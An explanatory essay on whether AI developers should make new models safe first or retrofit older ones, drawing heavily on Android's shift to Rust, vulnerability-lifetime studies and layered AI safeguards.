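# Making new AI components safe first versus retrofitting safety onto legacy systems

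## What does it mean to make new AI components safe first?

A developer that makes new AI components safe first gives safety work on its next model priority over safety work on what is already running. A component is any separately made part of an AI system, such as a model, a dataset, a filter or the software around the model. The developer changes the next model's training data, or the way training grades its answers, so that the model behaves better from the day of its release. It leaves the existing parts mostly alone, including older models that customers still use, datasets that date back years, and the filters and tools around them. Engineers, computing power and time are limited, so work on either new or existing parts usually leaves less for the other.

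The idea comes from software security. Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing more of its new code in programming languages that prevent one large class of security flaws. It left most of the old code in place, and the number of such flaws fell over the following years. The same approach might or might not work for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

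### The original in software

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner does not want, such as reveal passwords or run the attacker's own code. Memory errors are a common source of vulnerabilities. A running program keeps its data in memory, in effect a long row of numbered cells, and must track which cells hold what. The US National Security Agency's press release *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) describes memory errors as mistakes in code through which memory can be "accessed, written, allocated, or deallocated in unintended ways".

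Two kinds of memory bug are common. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside, say, 16 memory cells for a user's name, then copies in the input without checking its length. If a user sends 200 characters, the excess spills into neighbouring cells. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to overwrite the address of the program's next instruction and make the computer run code of their choice. In a use after free, a program frees a block of memory but keeps its address and later reads from it again. By then the block may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker put there.

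Much of the world's system software is written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to avoid these mistakes. A memory-safe language such as Rust takes over most of that job. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects ordinary code that could use a block of memory after giving it back. When the program runs, it checks each access to a list against the list's length, so the 200-character name causes an error or a crash and the attacker gains nothing. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) notes that such checks can slow programs and that getting code to compile in the strictest languages can take considerable work. Still, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rates memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw in *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025).

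Only code written in the safer language gets this protection. A company can rewrite its older code or try to make it safer as it stands. Google divides the second approach into three generations. Companies first patched flaws after they were found, then added mitigations that make flaws harder to exploit, and then began searching for flaws themselves. One way to search is with fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input to make it fail. Android's plan was to write new features in safer languages and change existing code mostly to fix bugs. Because old and new code then have to run side by side, Google also put money and engineering into making Rust and C++ work together.

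### How a language model comes about

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers in stages, and most developers show outsiders only some of the stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including the data and the intermediate versions.

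In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on smaller, more carefully chosen sets, some heavy in mathematics and code and some made up of long documents. All this took about 47 days on 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command". Given a question, a base model may produce more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems.

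Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. For Olmo 3, it took about nine days, with the team running each step several times at different settings. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers and learns the form of a useful reply. Developers then use reward signals, which are scores for outputs the model produces during training. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

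The score can come indirectly from people. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, workers rank alternative answers, and a separate reward model learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, limiting each update so that the language model keeps its command of language. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and uses the rankings to adjust the language model. For tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, a program can give the score.

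Reinforcement learning, which means training on such scores, reshapes attempts that the model already makes and, according to *What Broke & Why*, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Post-training therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A reward can also teach something that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a spread of goblin metaphors in the company's models to a score for playful style.

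In the last step, deployment, the developer loads the finished weights onto its servers and adds software around them. This software includes the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and classifiers, separate programs that scan the traffic for dangerous topics and can block a request or send it elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much this software can change a product, because the two products share the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the current model.

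OpenAI also layers its safeguards. Its *Path to Astra* lists refusals learned in post-training, classifiers around the model, and a search for abuse after the fact. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by some thirty governments, uses the term defence-in-depth for such combinations of safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. They limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

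### What carries over from one model to the next

A new AI model can be trained on old data, including the output of earlier models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, states that the model is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier one, so its weights may well be new. But its training data includes text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and material that OpenAI crawled from the web over a period starting around March 2013. It also includes synthetic data, meaning material produced by AI models, some of it from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 was itself trained partly on output from GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's output contributed to Astra's training both directly and through GPT-5.5.

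Code and tools also carry over, often by design. Poolside, which makes models for programming, says in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that "every part of the model pipeline should be built once" and then reused many times. It trained Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2 from scratch, but with the same tokenizer (the tool that cuts text into tokens), training code and evaluation tools. Its engineers defined the second model largely as a list of changes to the first. They changed four things in the architecture and training method and reworked parts of the data, and released XS.2 five weeks after its training began. The system also records where everything came from, so an engineer can trace a training token back to its source document.

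Developers can also reuse safeguards from one model in the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 was released with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Sometimes developers reuse the weights as well. The Olmo team built a reasoning model and a chat model on the same base, and *What Broke & Why* has its readers start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

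Outsiders can't easily tell how much reuse goes on across the industry. Many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, keep and modify. But most of these releases leave the training data and the full recipe undisclosed or only partly documented, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) points out. That report documents a model that went through much the same stages as Olmo 3.

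### New-first, retrofit, legacy

A developer's training pipeline is the data, reward signals, graders, training tasks and code it uses to produce models. One example is Poolside's shared system, called the Model Factory.

A new-first strategy applies safety measures to the components a developer makes from now on and leaves existing ones mostly as they are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes such measures, with alignment changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. These changes shape Astra but don't affect the weights of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already trained.

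A retrofit is a safety measure that a developer adds to a component after building or deploying it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company changed the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, which largely fixed the problem there. It also set out to correct the behaviour itself when training future releases. The new prompt is a retrofit because it left the models' finished weights unchanged. The work on future training is a new-first measure.

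A legacy model is one still in use after its developer has released a successor. Claude Opus 4.8 became one in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it described as substantially stronger across the board. On *Model deprecations*, a page that tracks which models customers can still use, Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 as the replacement for several older ones. The company uses "legacy" more narrowly, for a model that will get no further updates. It calls a model retired once requests to it fail, and it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. For instance, Anthropic gave notice on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A developer can retire only the models it hosts. Poolside has published the weights of Laguna XS.2, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model indefinitely.

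Some cases are borderline. If a developer puts a new filter in front of an old model, the measure counts as a retrofit because the model it protects already exists. Cleaning an old dataset before training the next model is a retrofit to the dataset and a new-first measure for the model.

### Three claims and the meaning of "most"

People who discuss this strategy often conflate three claims. The first is that new components should take priority, so the next month of work should go to the next model. The second is that safe new components are enough, so the remaining risk is acceptable even if nobody improves the old ones. The third and most sweeping is that developers can ignore old components altogether, ending patches and monitoring as well as larger repairs.

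In Android, for example, Google focuses first on making new code safe and sees no need to throw away or rewrite all the old code. It also says it remains committed to patching flaws, adding mitigations and hunting for vulnerabilities in existing code.

A fourth statement, that securing only new components would deliver most of the available risk reduction, needs a measure. "Most" here means more than half of what a developer could achieve by acting on everything, new and old. Let risk be expected harm, that is, the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity and then added up. Write R₀ for the risk if the developer does nothing, R_new for the risk if it acts only on new components, and R_all for the risk if it acts on all of them. The share that the new-first strategy delivers is then

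(R₀ − R_new) / (R₀ − R_all)

and the strategy delivers most of the reduction if this share is above one half.

Suppose, with invented figures, that R₀ is 100, R_new is 50 and R_all is 20. The share is 50/80, or 62.5%, so making new components safe achieves most of the possible reduction. This share excludes the 20 units of risk that no available measure removes. But if the public would accept a risk of no more than 30, making only the new components safe would not be enough. A developer that ignored the old ones would miss a further reduction of 30 units, from 50 to 20.

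It also doesn't follow that new components should come first. If the measures on new components save 50 units but take ten months of a team's work, they save 5 units per month of work. If retrofits take three months and save 30 units whenever the team does them, they save 10 units per month of work. A team with only three months to spend should then start with the retrofits.

The three risks also have to cover the same period. A safer new model prevents nothing until people use it, and its effect grows as they switch from older models, so the same measures can fall short of half over one year and exceed it over five.

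## What does the software evidence show?

### Android's record since 2019

Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) gives two reasons for starting with new code. Android had tens of millions of lines of C and C++, more than its engineers could rewrite, and about half of its memory bugs came from changes made less than a year earlier. Writing new code in Rust could therefore prevent many new memory bugs.

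Google tracks the results through the Android security bulletin, a monthly list of fixed flaws. The counts cover high- and critical-severity flaws reported by outside researchers or Google staff. Google (2022) described the fall up to 2022 and later extended the series to 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) added the share for 2025.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all listed flaws |
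|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

The 2024 count is projected from the 27 flaws listed by September. The count rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of reports that year, but the share kept falling. Memory errors account for around 70% of vulnerabilities across the industry.

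Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and engineers were still adding C++, though less each year. Most new code in Android 13, released in 2022, was memory-safe, but largely because of Java and Kotlin. Rust made up only about 21% of the new code in low-level languages. In the code Google writes for Android, Rust additions matched C++ additions in 2024 and slightly exceeded them in 2025.

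The share of flaws that involve memory overstates the improvement somewhat, because it also falls when other kinds of flaw become more common. The counts and shares imply roughly 70 other flaws in 2019, 150 in 2022 and 115 in 2024. If there had been only 70 others in 2022, the memory share would have been 55% instead of 36%. The count of memory flaws is better evidence, and it fell by 84% from 2019 to 2024.

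Memory flaws also tend to be more severe than other flaws. In 2022 they made up 36% of the listed flaws but 86% of the critical ones, and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. Many of the other flaws were logic errors in Java code, which tend to be less severe. The fall in memory flaws therefore removed some of the most dangerous flaws in the system.

The bulletins for late 2026 can't yet extend the series, because the reported totals cover all kinds of flaw. The October bulletin listed 25 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*). The November one listed 216, of which 23 were critical (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*). A jump that large within a month also illustrates that such counts depend on how many flaws people find and fix at a given time, as well as on how many exist.

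### How flaws can decline while old code stays

Google's explanation rests on how long flaws survive. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the code change that introduces it to the change that fixes it. Suppose that every month engineers find and fix the same fraction of the remaining flaws, however old those flaws are. The number left then shrinks in the way a radioactive material does. If the mean lifetime is L, engineers remove a fraction dt/L of the flaws in a short time dt, and code of age t has a density of

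D(t) = D₀ · exp(−t/L)

Here D₀ is the density when the code was new, and vulnerability density means the number of security flaws per million lines.

Google applies this to five-year-old code with two values of L. A 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues found a mean flaw lifetime of 1,501 days in open-source software. Five years is about 1,826 days, so t/L is 1.22, and exp(1.22) is 3.4. Five-year-old code would then have 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. In Android and in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, flaws lasted about 2.5 years on average, so t/L is 2 and the reduction would be exp(2), or 7.4 times. Half of the flaws are gone after about 2.8 years in the first case and 1.7 years in the second.

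An invented example shows what this means for a code base that is still growing. Suppose engineers add a million lines of C++ a year, containing 1,000 flaws, and the mean lifetime is 2.5 years. After many years, fixes balance additions at a stock of 1,000 × 2.5 = 2,500 flaws. The team then cuts new C++ to 200,000 lines a year and writes the rest in a language that adds no memory flaws. The stock now heads towards 200 × 2.5 = 500, and after t years it stands at

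500 + 2,000 · exp(−t/2.5)

After five years about 770 flaws are left, 69% fewer than before, although the code base has gained another million lines of C++.

Google simulated a slower change in a code base that doubles every six years, where flaws last 2.5 years on average. New code moves to memory-safe languages over ten years, slowly at first and again at the end, and engineers change the old code mostly to fix bugs. In the final year, the code base has more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory flaws. If the new code had stayed in unsafe languages, the flaws would have doubled every six years along with the code.

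Google built the decay into the simulation as an assumption, so the simulation is not independent evidence that old code becomes safer. It does show that the decay and a change in new code are together enough to bring the total down.

### How safe is the new code?

The argument also holds only if the new code contains few flaws. Vander Stoep estimates about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust in Android, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in roughly 5 million lines.

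That flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images, and Google fixed it before any public release. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10. The flaw was in unsafe Rust, the part of the language where programmers can do things the compiler can't check, such as working directly with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Attackers could not have exploited the flaw on a phone that uses Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo places guard pages around some of the blocks of memory it gives to programs, and a program that writes into a guard page crashes.

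The Rust density is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw. If flaws turn up at random, a count of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust at the end of 2022, so about 70% of the 2025 total was less than three years old. If flaws last 2.5 years on average before someone finds them, only a third of those in one-year-old code would have been found. Applying both corrections in full raises the Rust density to about 3.4 per million lines, still about 300 times lower than that of C and C++.

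The C and C++ figure is also uncertain. At 1,000 flaws per million lines, 20 million lines would have contained 20,000 flaws, but the bulletins listed 223 memory flaws in 2019. The estimate may include flaws that were too minor for the bulletins or that Google caught before release. It may also overrepresent riskier components. In 2022 Google gave a similar density for "many" C and C++ components, citing media, Bluetooth and NFC as examples. If the average for all C and C++ code were ten times lower, Rust would still be about 30 times safer on the pessimistic estimate.

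More flaws in Rust code have since come to light. In December 2025, *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, recorded one in the Rust version of Binder, a Linux driver that carries messages between parts of Android. Different parts of the program could change the same list at once, and the fault again involved unsafe code. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reports that an attacker could not use the flaw to steal data or take over the machine. However, the OSV entry's severity score of 7.8 also assumes a high impact on the confidentiality and integrity of data.

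Rust's standard library, the ready-made code that comes with the language, has also had flaws. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes several that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI-powered scanner. Much of the library relies on unsafe code behind a safe interface, and that code sometimes relies on other code to behave correctly when it may not. As a result, even a program written entirely in safe Rust could in some cases corrupt memory or behave unpredictably. Rust's guarantee therefore depends on shared, trusted code being correct, and a mistake there can affect many programs at once.

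Google also found the safer language quicker to work with. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom write both. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Developers chose which language to use for each job, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of work. But the Android team didn't have to accept slower development in exchange for safety, which must have made the policy easier to sustain.

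### How much of the fall came from new code alone?

Google prioritized moving new Android code to safer languages, but it also kept working on the old code. It put Scudo on production devices, along with several tools that catch bad memory accesses, and fuzzed existing code more. In Android 11 it also began to set C and C++ memory to known values automatically, because programs that read uninitialized memory had caused 3–5% of Android's vulnerabilities.

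Work on old code can raise or lower the yearly count of published flaws. Fuzzing adds flaws to the bulletin in the year it finds them and leaves fewer for later years. A protective memory allocator such as Scudo may leave the count unchanged even when it stops attackers from exploiting flaws. Vander Stoep notes that Google will keep publishing sufficiently severe flaws that Scudo could have stopped, because not every Android device uses it yet.

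The decay formula allows a rough test of whether new code can account for the whole fall. Suppose that the yearly count rises and falls with the stock of flaws, and that in 2019 Android had cut its unsafe additions overnight to a third of their earlier level. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, the count for 2024 would be

223 × (1/3 + 2/3 × exp(−2)) ≈ 94

Google projected 36 flaws. It is a reasonable guess that unsafe additions fell to a third of their earlier level, because memory errors' share of all flaws fell to about a third of its 2019 level and Google finds that this share closely follows the languages used for new code. But the additions fell gradually, which should have left more than 94 flaws. Reducing unsafe additions would have led to 36 flaws only if Android had cut them by about 97% in 2019. A shorter lifetime doesn't explain the difference either, because the remaining third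 of the additions would by itself produce about 74 flaws a year.

So the mix of languages in new code probably explains only part of the fall. Google also finds that Android did better than its simulation, and suggests that parallel work on old code may be one reason. Another may be which components were written in Rust. Early ones included Keystore2, which handles cryptographic keys, and the software for ultra-wideband radio. If such components would have had more flaws than average in C++, each line of Rust prevented more flaws than the formula assumes. Chance also matters because the yearly counts are so small.

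Google makes a fair case that hardening can't be the main cause. It concedes that correlation need not mean causation, but points out that other projects adopted the same tools and saw no comparable change in their mix of flaws. Both explanations can be partly right, because safer new code prevented most new flaws and work on old code may have removed existing ones faster.

This limits what we can learn from Android about the share defined earlier, (R₀ − R_new) / (R₀ − R_all). The 36 flaws remained after Google had worked on both new and old code, so they are closer to R_all than to R_new. To measure R_new, a company would have to change its new code and stop hardening the old, which Google never did. R₀ is the yearly count Android would have reached by 2024 if Google had done nothing, not the 2019 count. It would be about 400 if Android grew as fast as the code in Google's simulation. Compared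 with 400, even 94 flaws would have been a large improvement, and the change to new code would have delivered most of the reduction. But that result comes from the model, and no one has observed it directly.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No other large project seems to have published a yearly series like Android's. Linux has accepted Rust code since version 6.1, and Android's 6.12 kernel includes its first production driver in Rust. The Binder flaw was the first in the Linux kernel's Rust code to be listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. It was announced alongside more than 150 entries for C code, but these counts are little evidence of relative safety because the kernel has far more C than Rust. For Windows, there is no comparable public evidence of a fall after a change in new code.

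Chrome is the most useful comparison, because Google hardened it heavily while leaving the vast majority of its code in C++. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that memory errors made up around 70% of 912 serious bugs since 2015. Google's response included MiraclePtr, a protection against use-after-free bugs. When a program frees a block of memory but still has a pointer to it, MiraclePtr overwrites the block and prevents it from being reused while the pointer remains. Google (2024) explains that a program that then uses the block will often crash, whereas before an attacker might have taken control. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that 97% of Chrome's first-party code now passes strict compiler checks for unsafe buffers.

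Memory errors still account for a large share of Chrome's security flaws. Chrome 156, released in October 2026, fixed 353 flaws, including 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs, according to *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026). Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) labels the two kinds separately, so the counts can be added to give about 82% of the fixes.

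That fits Google's view that hardening alone doesn't change the mix of flaws, but it is a weak test. Unlike the older count, the 353 fixes aren't limited to serious flaws. They also came after AI search tools had sharply increased the number of bugs found, and those tools may be better at spotting memory errors than other mistakes. MiraclePtr is meant to make flaws harder to exploit, which a count of flaws doesn't measure.

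Google expects C++ protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years, and it is moving Chrome towards Rust. It uses Rust to replace existing code as well as to build new features. For example, it has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, which handle whatever a website sends. It looks for "bug nests", its term for old code with a long record of flaws, and rewrites those first. In early 2026 the Chrome team also began to move an existing security component of the browser's central process to Rust, as Bawa (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*. In the same months it extended a protective allocator to Skia, Chrome's graphics library.

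AI may be making such rewrites less work. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company's engineers used AI to translate giflib, an old C library for GIF images, into Rust. 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that the engineers compared the C and Rust versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and fuzzed them for six days. The tests exposed a memory flaw in the C version that an earlier patch had introduced. By the time outside researchers reported it, Google was already running the Rust version and was not affected.

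The new library runs about as fast as the old one, and because it is memory-safe, Google could remove the sandbox that had isolated the decoder. Engineers still had to correct the AI's work by hand, especially in the code that connects Rust to C. The library has only about 3,000 lines, so the project doesn't overturn Google's 2021 judgment that rewriting tens of millions of lines was not feasible. But it makes replacing small, exposed pieces of old code more practical, while making new code safe remains the first priority.

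## Does old code really become safe?

Google leaves most of Android's old C and C++ in place partly because it expects that code to get safer as people find and fix its flaws. Its decay formula uses two mean vulnerability lifetimes, and the longer one, 1,501 days, comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). Google's summary leaves out several of the paper's other findings, some of which are less reassuring.

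### How long flaws last

The researchers collected 5,914 flaws from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. Each flaw had an entry in the CVE catalogue and a known fix. The date of a fix is easy to look up, but developers rarely record when a flaw got into the code, so the researchers estimated that date from the fix. They used Git, a tool that stores a project's history, to find the earlier changes that last touched the lines a fix removed and the lines next to those it added. Then they averaged the dates of those changes, weighting each by the number of lines it accounted for. Suppose a fix in 2020 involves four lines, three of them last changed in 2014 and one in 2018. The estimated origin is then 2015, and the lifetime is five years.

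To check the method, the researchers ran it on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced. Its estimates were on average 117 days too long, compared with a true mean lifetime of 1,248 days. Single estimates are much less reliable, because the errors have a standard deviation of about two and a half years, so the researchers worked only with averages over at least 20 flaws. They estimated lifetimes for 5,436 flaws in all.

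The table shows the mean lifetimes for seven of the projects. The third column applies Google's decay formula to each.

| Project | Mean lifetime | Reduction in flaws per line after five years | Trend in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 11.1-fold | rising |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 years | 5.3-fold | none clear |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.9-fold | none clear |
| Linux | 4.7 years | 2.9-fold | rising |
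| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 2.0-fold | rising, on less data |
| PHP | 7.9 years | 1.9-fold | rising, on less data |
| tcpdump | 8.7 years | 1.8-fold | none clear |
| All flaws | 4.1 years | 3.4-fold | rising |

The age of code is a poor guide to its safety unless you also know the project. Chromium, Firefox and Linux account for 77% of the flaws, so they dominate the overall mean lifetime. If each of the 11 projects counts equally, the mean lifetime is 5.3 years and the five-year reduction is only 2.6-fold.

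Other results support Google's approach. The lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve, as the formula requires, except for the few flaws that lasted longer than about 14 years. Within a project, memory flaws lasted about as long as other kinds, so applying a general lifetime to them is reasonable.

### Lifetimes grow as code ages

Google's formula treats the mean lifetime of a flaw as fixed. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it rose by about 43 days a year, so flaws fixed in later years had been in the code for longer. At that rate, another decade would add more than a year to the mean.

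The researchers found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws, which would have left a larger share of old ones to fix. If that had happened, young flaws should have become scarce among the fixes, and the curve should have changed shape. Instead, it stayed exponential and stretched.

Part of the rise may simply reflect the project's age, since a flaw cannot be older than the project itself. If flaws last 2.5 years on average and developers add them at a steady rate, the flaws fixed in a project's fifth year will have an average age of 1.7 years. By the tenth year the average will be 2.3 years, even if people find flaws just as quickly as before. This effect could matter for a fairly young project such as Chromium.

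The lifetimes of flaws also rise with the overall age of the code. If old code were no safer per line than new code, the flaws people fix would be, on average, as old as the code around them. If flaws decayed at a constant rate, their mean lifetime would level off while the code kept ageing. The projects fall somewhere between these cases: their flaws are younger than the surrounding code, so finding and fixing them does some good, but in most projects both ages keep rising.

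In some projects, including Chromium, the gap between the two ages is widening. Alexopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that parts of the old code have matured and that people no longer find flaws there. Another explanation may be that nobody is looking for them. The researchers doubt that people search old code very differently from even older code, but they did not measure the effort spent on either.

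### The record of OpenBSD

Researchers earlier debated whether finding flaws makes software safer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, which would suggest that the number remaining hardly falls. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period.

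Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so the supply was shrinking slowly. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, Google's formula would give a 4.5-fold fall between the halves, to about 13 reports. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days (about 4.1 years), it would give about 23, which is compatible with 28 given the small numbers. OpenBSD therefore fits the slower of Google's two rates better.

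Even that fit is loose, because Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not describe their data. Only one of the seven models they tried passed their tests, and in that model each new find reduces the rate of later discoveries by less than the one before. By that model's estimate, people had reported 68% of the original flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 still in the code.

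The difference between old and new code was also small. In the four years after release, people reported 5.8 flaws per million lines in the 1998 code and 6.2 per million in the lines that the next seven versions added or changed. The true gap was probably wider, because the count of new lines includes some old files that developers had renamed and slightly edited. The developers had audited the old code thoroughly before 1998, which should have made it safer than most code of its age.

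In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. In both projects, the density of known flaws in inherited code mostly fell from release to release, while the density in new code fluctuated without clearly improving. They warn that recent releases may hold undiscovered flaws, so the fall near the end of their series is partly an artefact.

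Shi and colleagues put the median lifetime of a Firefox flaw at 308 days, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues put it at 1,082 days. One reason is that Shi and colleagues date a flaw from the latest change that could have introduced it, and they treat everything from before March 2011 as if it began then. The choice of starting date can greatly change the estimated lifetime and any decay rate based on it.

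### The honeymoon effect

Old code may also be easier to attack because attackers know it well. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined when the first few exploitable flaws became public in 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows and Firefox. In 62% of the releases, the time from release to the first flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the easiest flaws were found first, since each flaw should then take longer to find than the last. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days. The researchers call this initial period the honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' need to learn a new release.

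Reusing code shortens the time before someone finds the first flaw in a new release. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected earlier versions, and 61% of the flaws in Windows Vista came from older versions of Windows. Clark and colleagues conclude that long use doesn't make code secure, because it also gives attackers time to study the code.

This is less of a challenge to Google than it seems, because most of the code in a new release is usually old. In OpenBSD, only about 5% of the lines in an average release were new or changed. If the same was true of the 38 packages, 5% of the lines contained 23% of the first flaws, so a new line was nearly six times as likely as an old one to contain the first flaw. New code can therefore have far more flaws per line even when attackers find most of the flaws they use in old code.

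### Flaws that nobody has found

Researchers can measure how long a flaw lasted only after someone has found and fixed it. The average therefore leaves out latent flaws, which nobody has found, however old they are. This is why Ozment and Schechter treat their median lifetime of 2.6 years for the original flaws as a lower bound.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose some new code contains 1,000 flaws. People can find 800 of them with current tools, and those last 2.5 years on average. The other 200 are beyond current tools. After t years, the number left is

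800 · exp(−t/2.5) + 200

After five years about 308 flaws remain, so their density has fallen 3.2-fold. If people could have found all 1,000, only 135 would remain, and the density would have fallen 7.4-fold. Because people can't find 200 of them, the density can never fall more than 5-fold. But in both cases, a researcher who measured the lifetimes of fixed flaws would get the same exponential curve, with a mean of 2.5 years.

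Latent flaws can also make a new-first strategy look more effective than it is. Take the earlier example of a team that adds a million lines of C++ a year, containing 1,000 flaws, and then cuts back to 200,000 lines a year. Suppose that current tools can't find a fifth of the flaws. After ten years at the old pace, the code holds about 2,000 findable flaws and 2,000 others. Five years after the cut, the findable flaws have fallen to about 620, but the others have risen to 2,200. The number of flaws reported each year falls by 69%, because it depends only on the findable ones, while the total number in the code falls by 30%. Android's falling counts could reflect a similar decline in all flaws or a decline mainly in the findable ones.

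A flaw does no harm while nobody can find it. It becomes dangerous when better tools for finding flaws arrive, because attackers can use them on old code too.

### What AI found in old code in 2026

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the browser's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. Attackers would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

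One of the bugs had been in a form element's code for 15 years. Another was 20 years old and was in Firefox's support for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. A third was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an even older flaw, which the model found in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other computer has confirmed receiving. An attacker could send a confirmation with a starting number so far out of range that the system's arithmetic overflowed. The system treated the number as both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. It then deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to it, and crashed.

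OpenBSD's developers had added that 27-year-old code in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin, and reviewers had missed the flaw for decades. The search that found it took about a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings.

A few striking examples don't show the typical age of the flaws AI finds. Mozilla gives an exact age for only two of the 12 bugs it describes, and Carlini and colleagues report only that many of theirs are ten or twenty years old. A batch of 423 bugs should include a few very old ones. If the lifetimes of flaws in Firefox follow an exponential curve with a mean of 3.7 years, about seven of the 423 (1.7%) would be older than 15 years and about two (0.4%) older than 20. The curve is less reliable at such ages, but Mozilla's two dated bugs fit the old pattern well enough.

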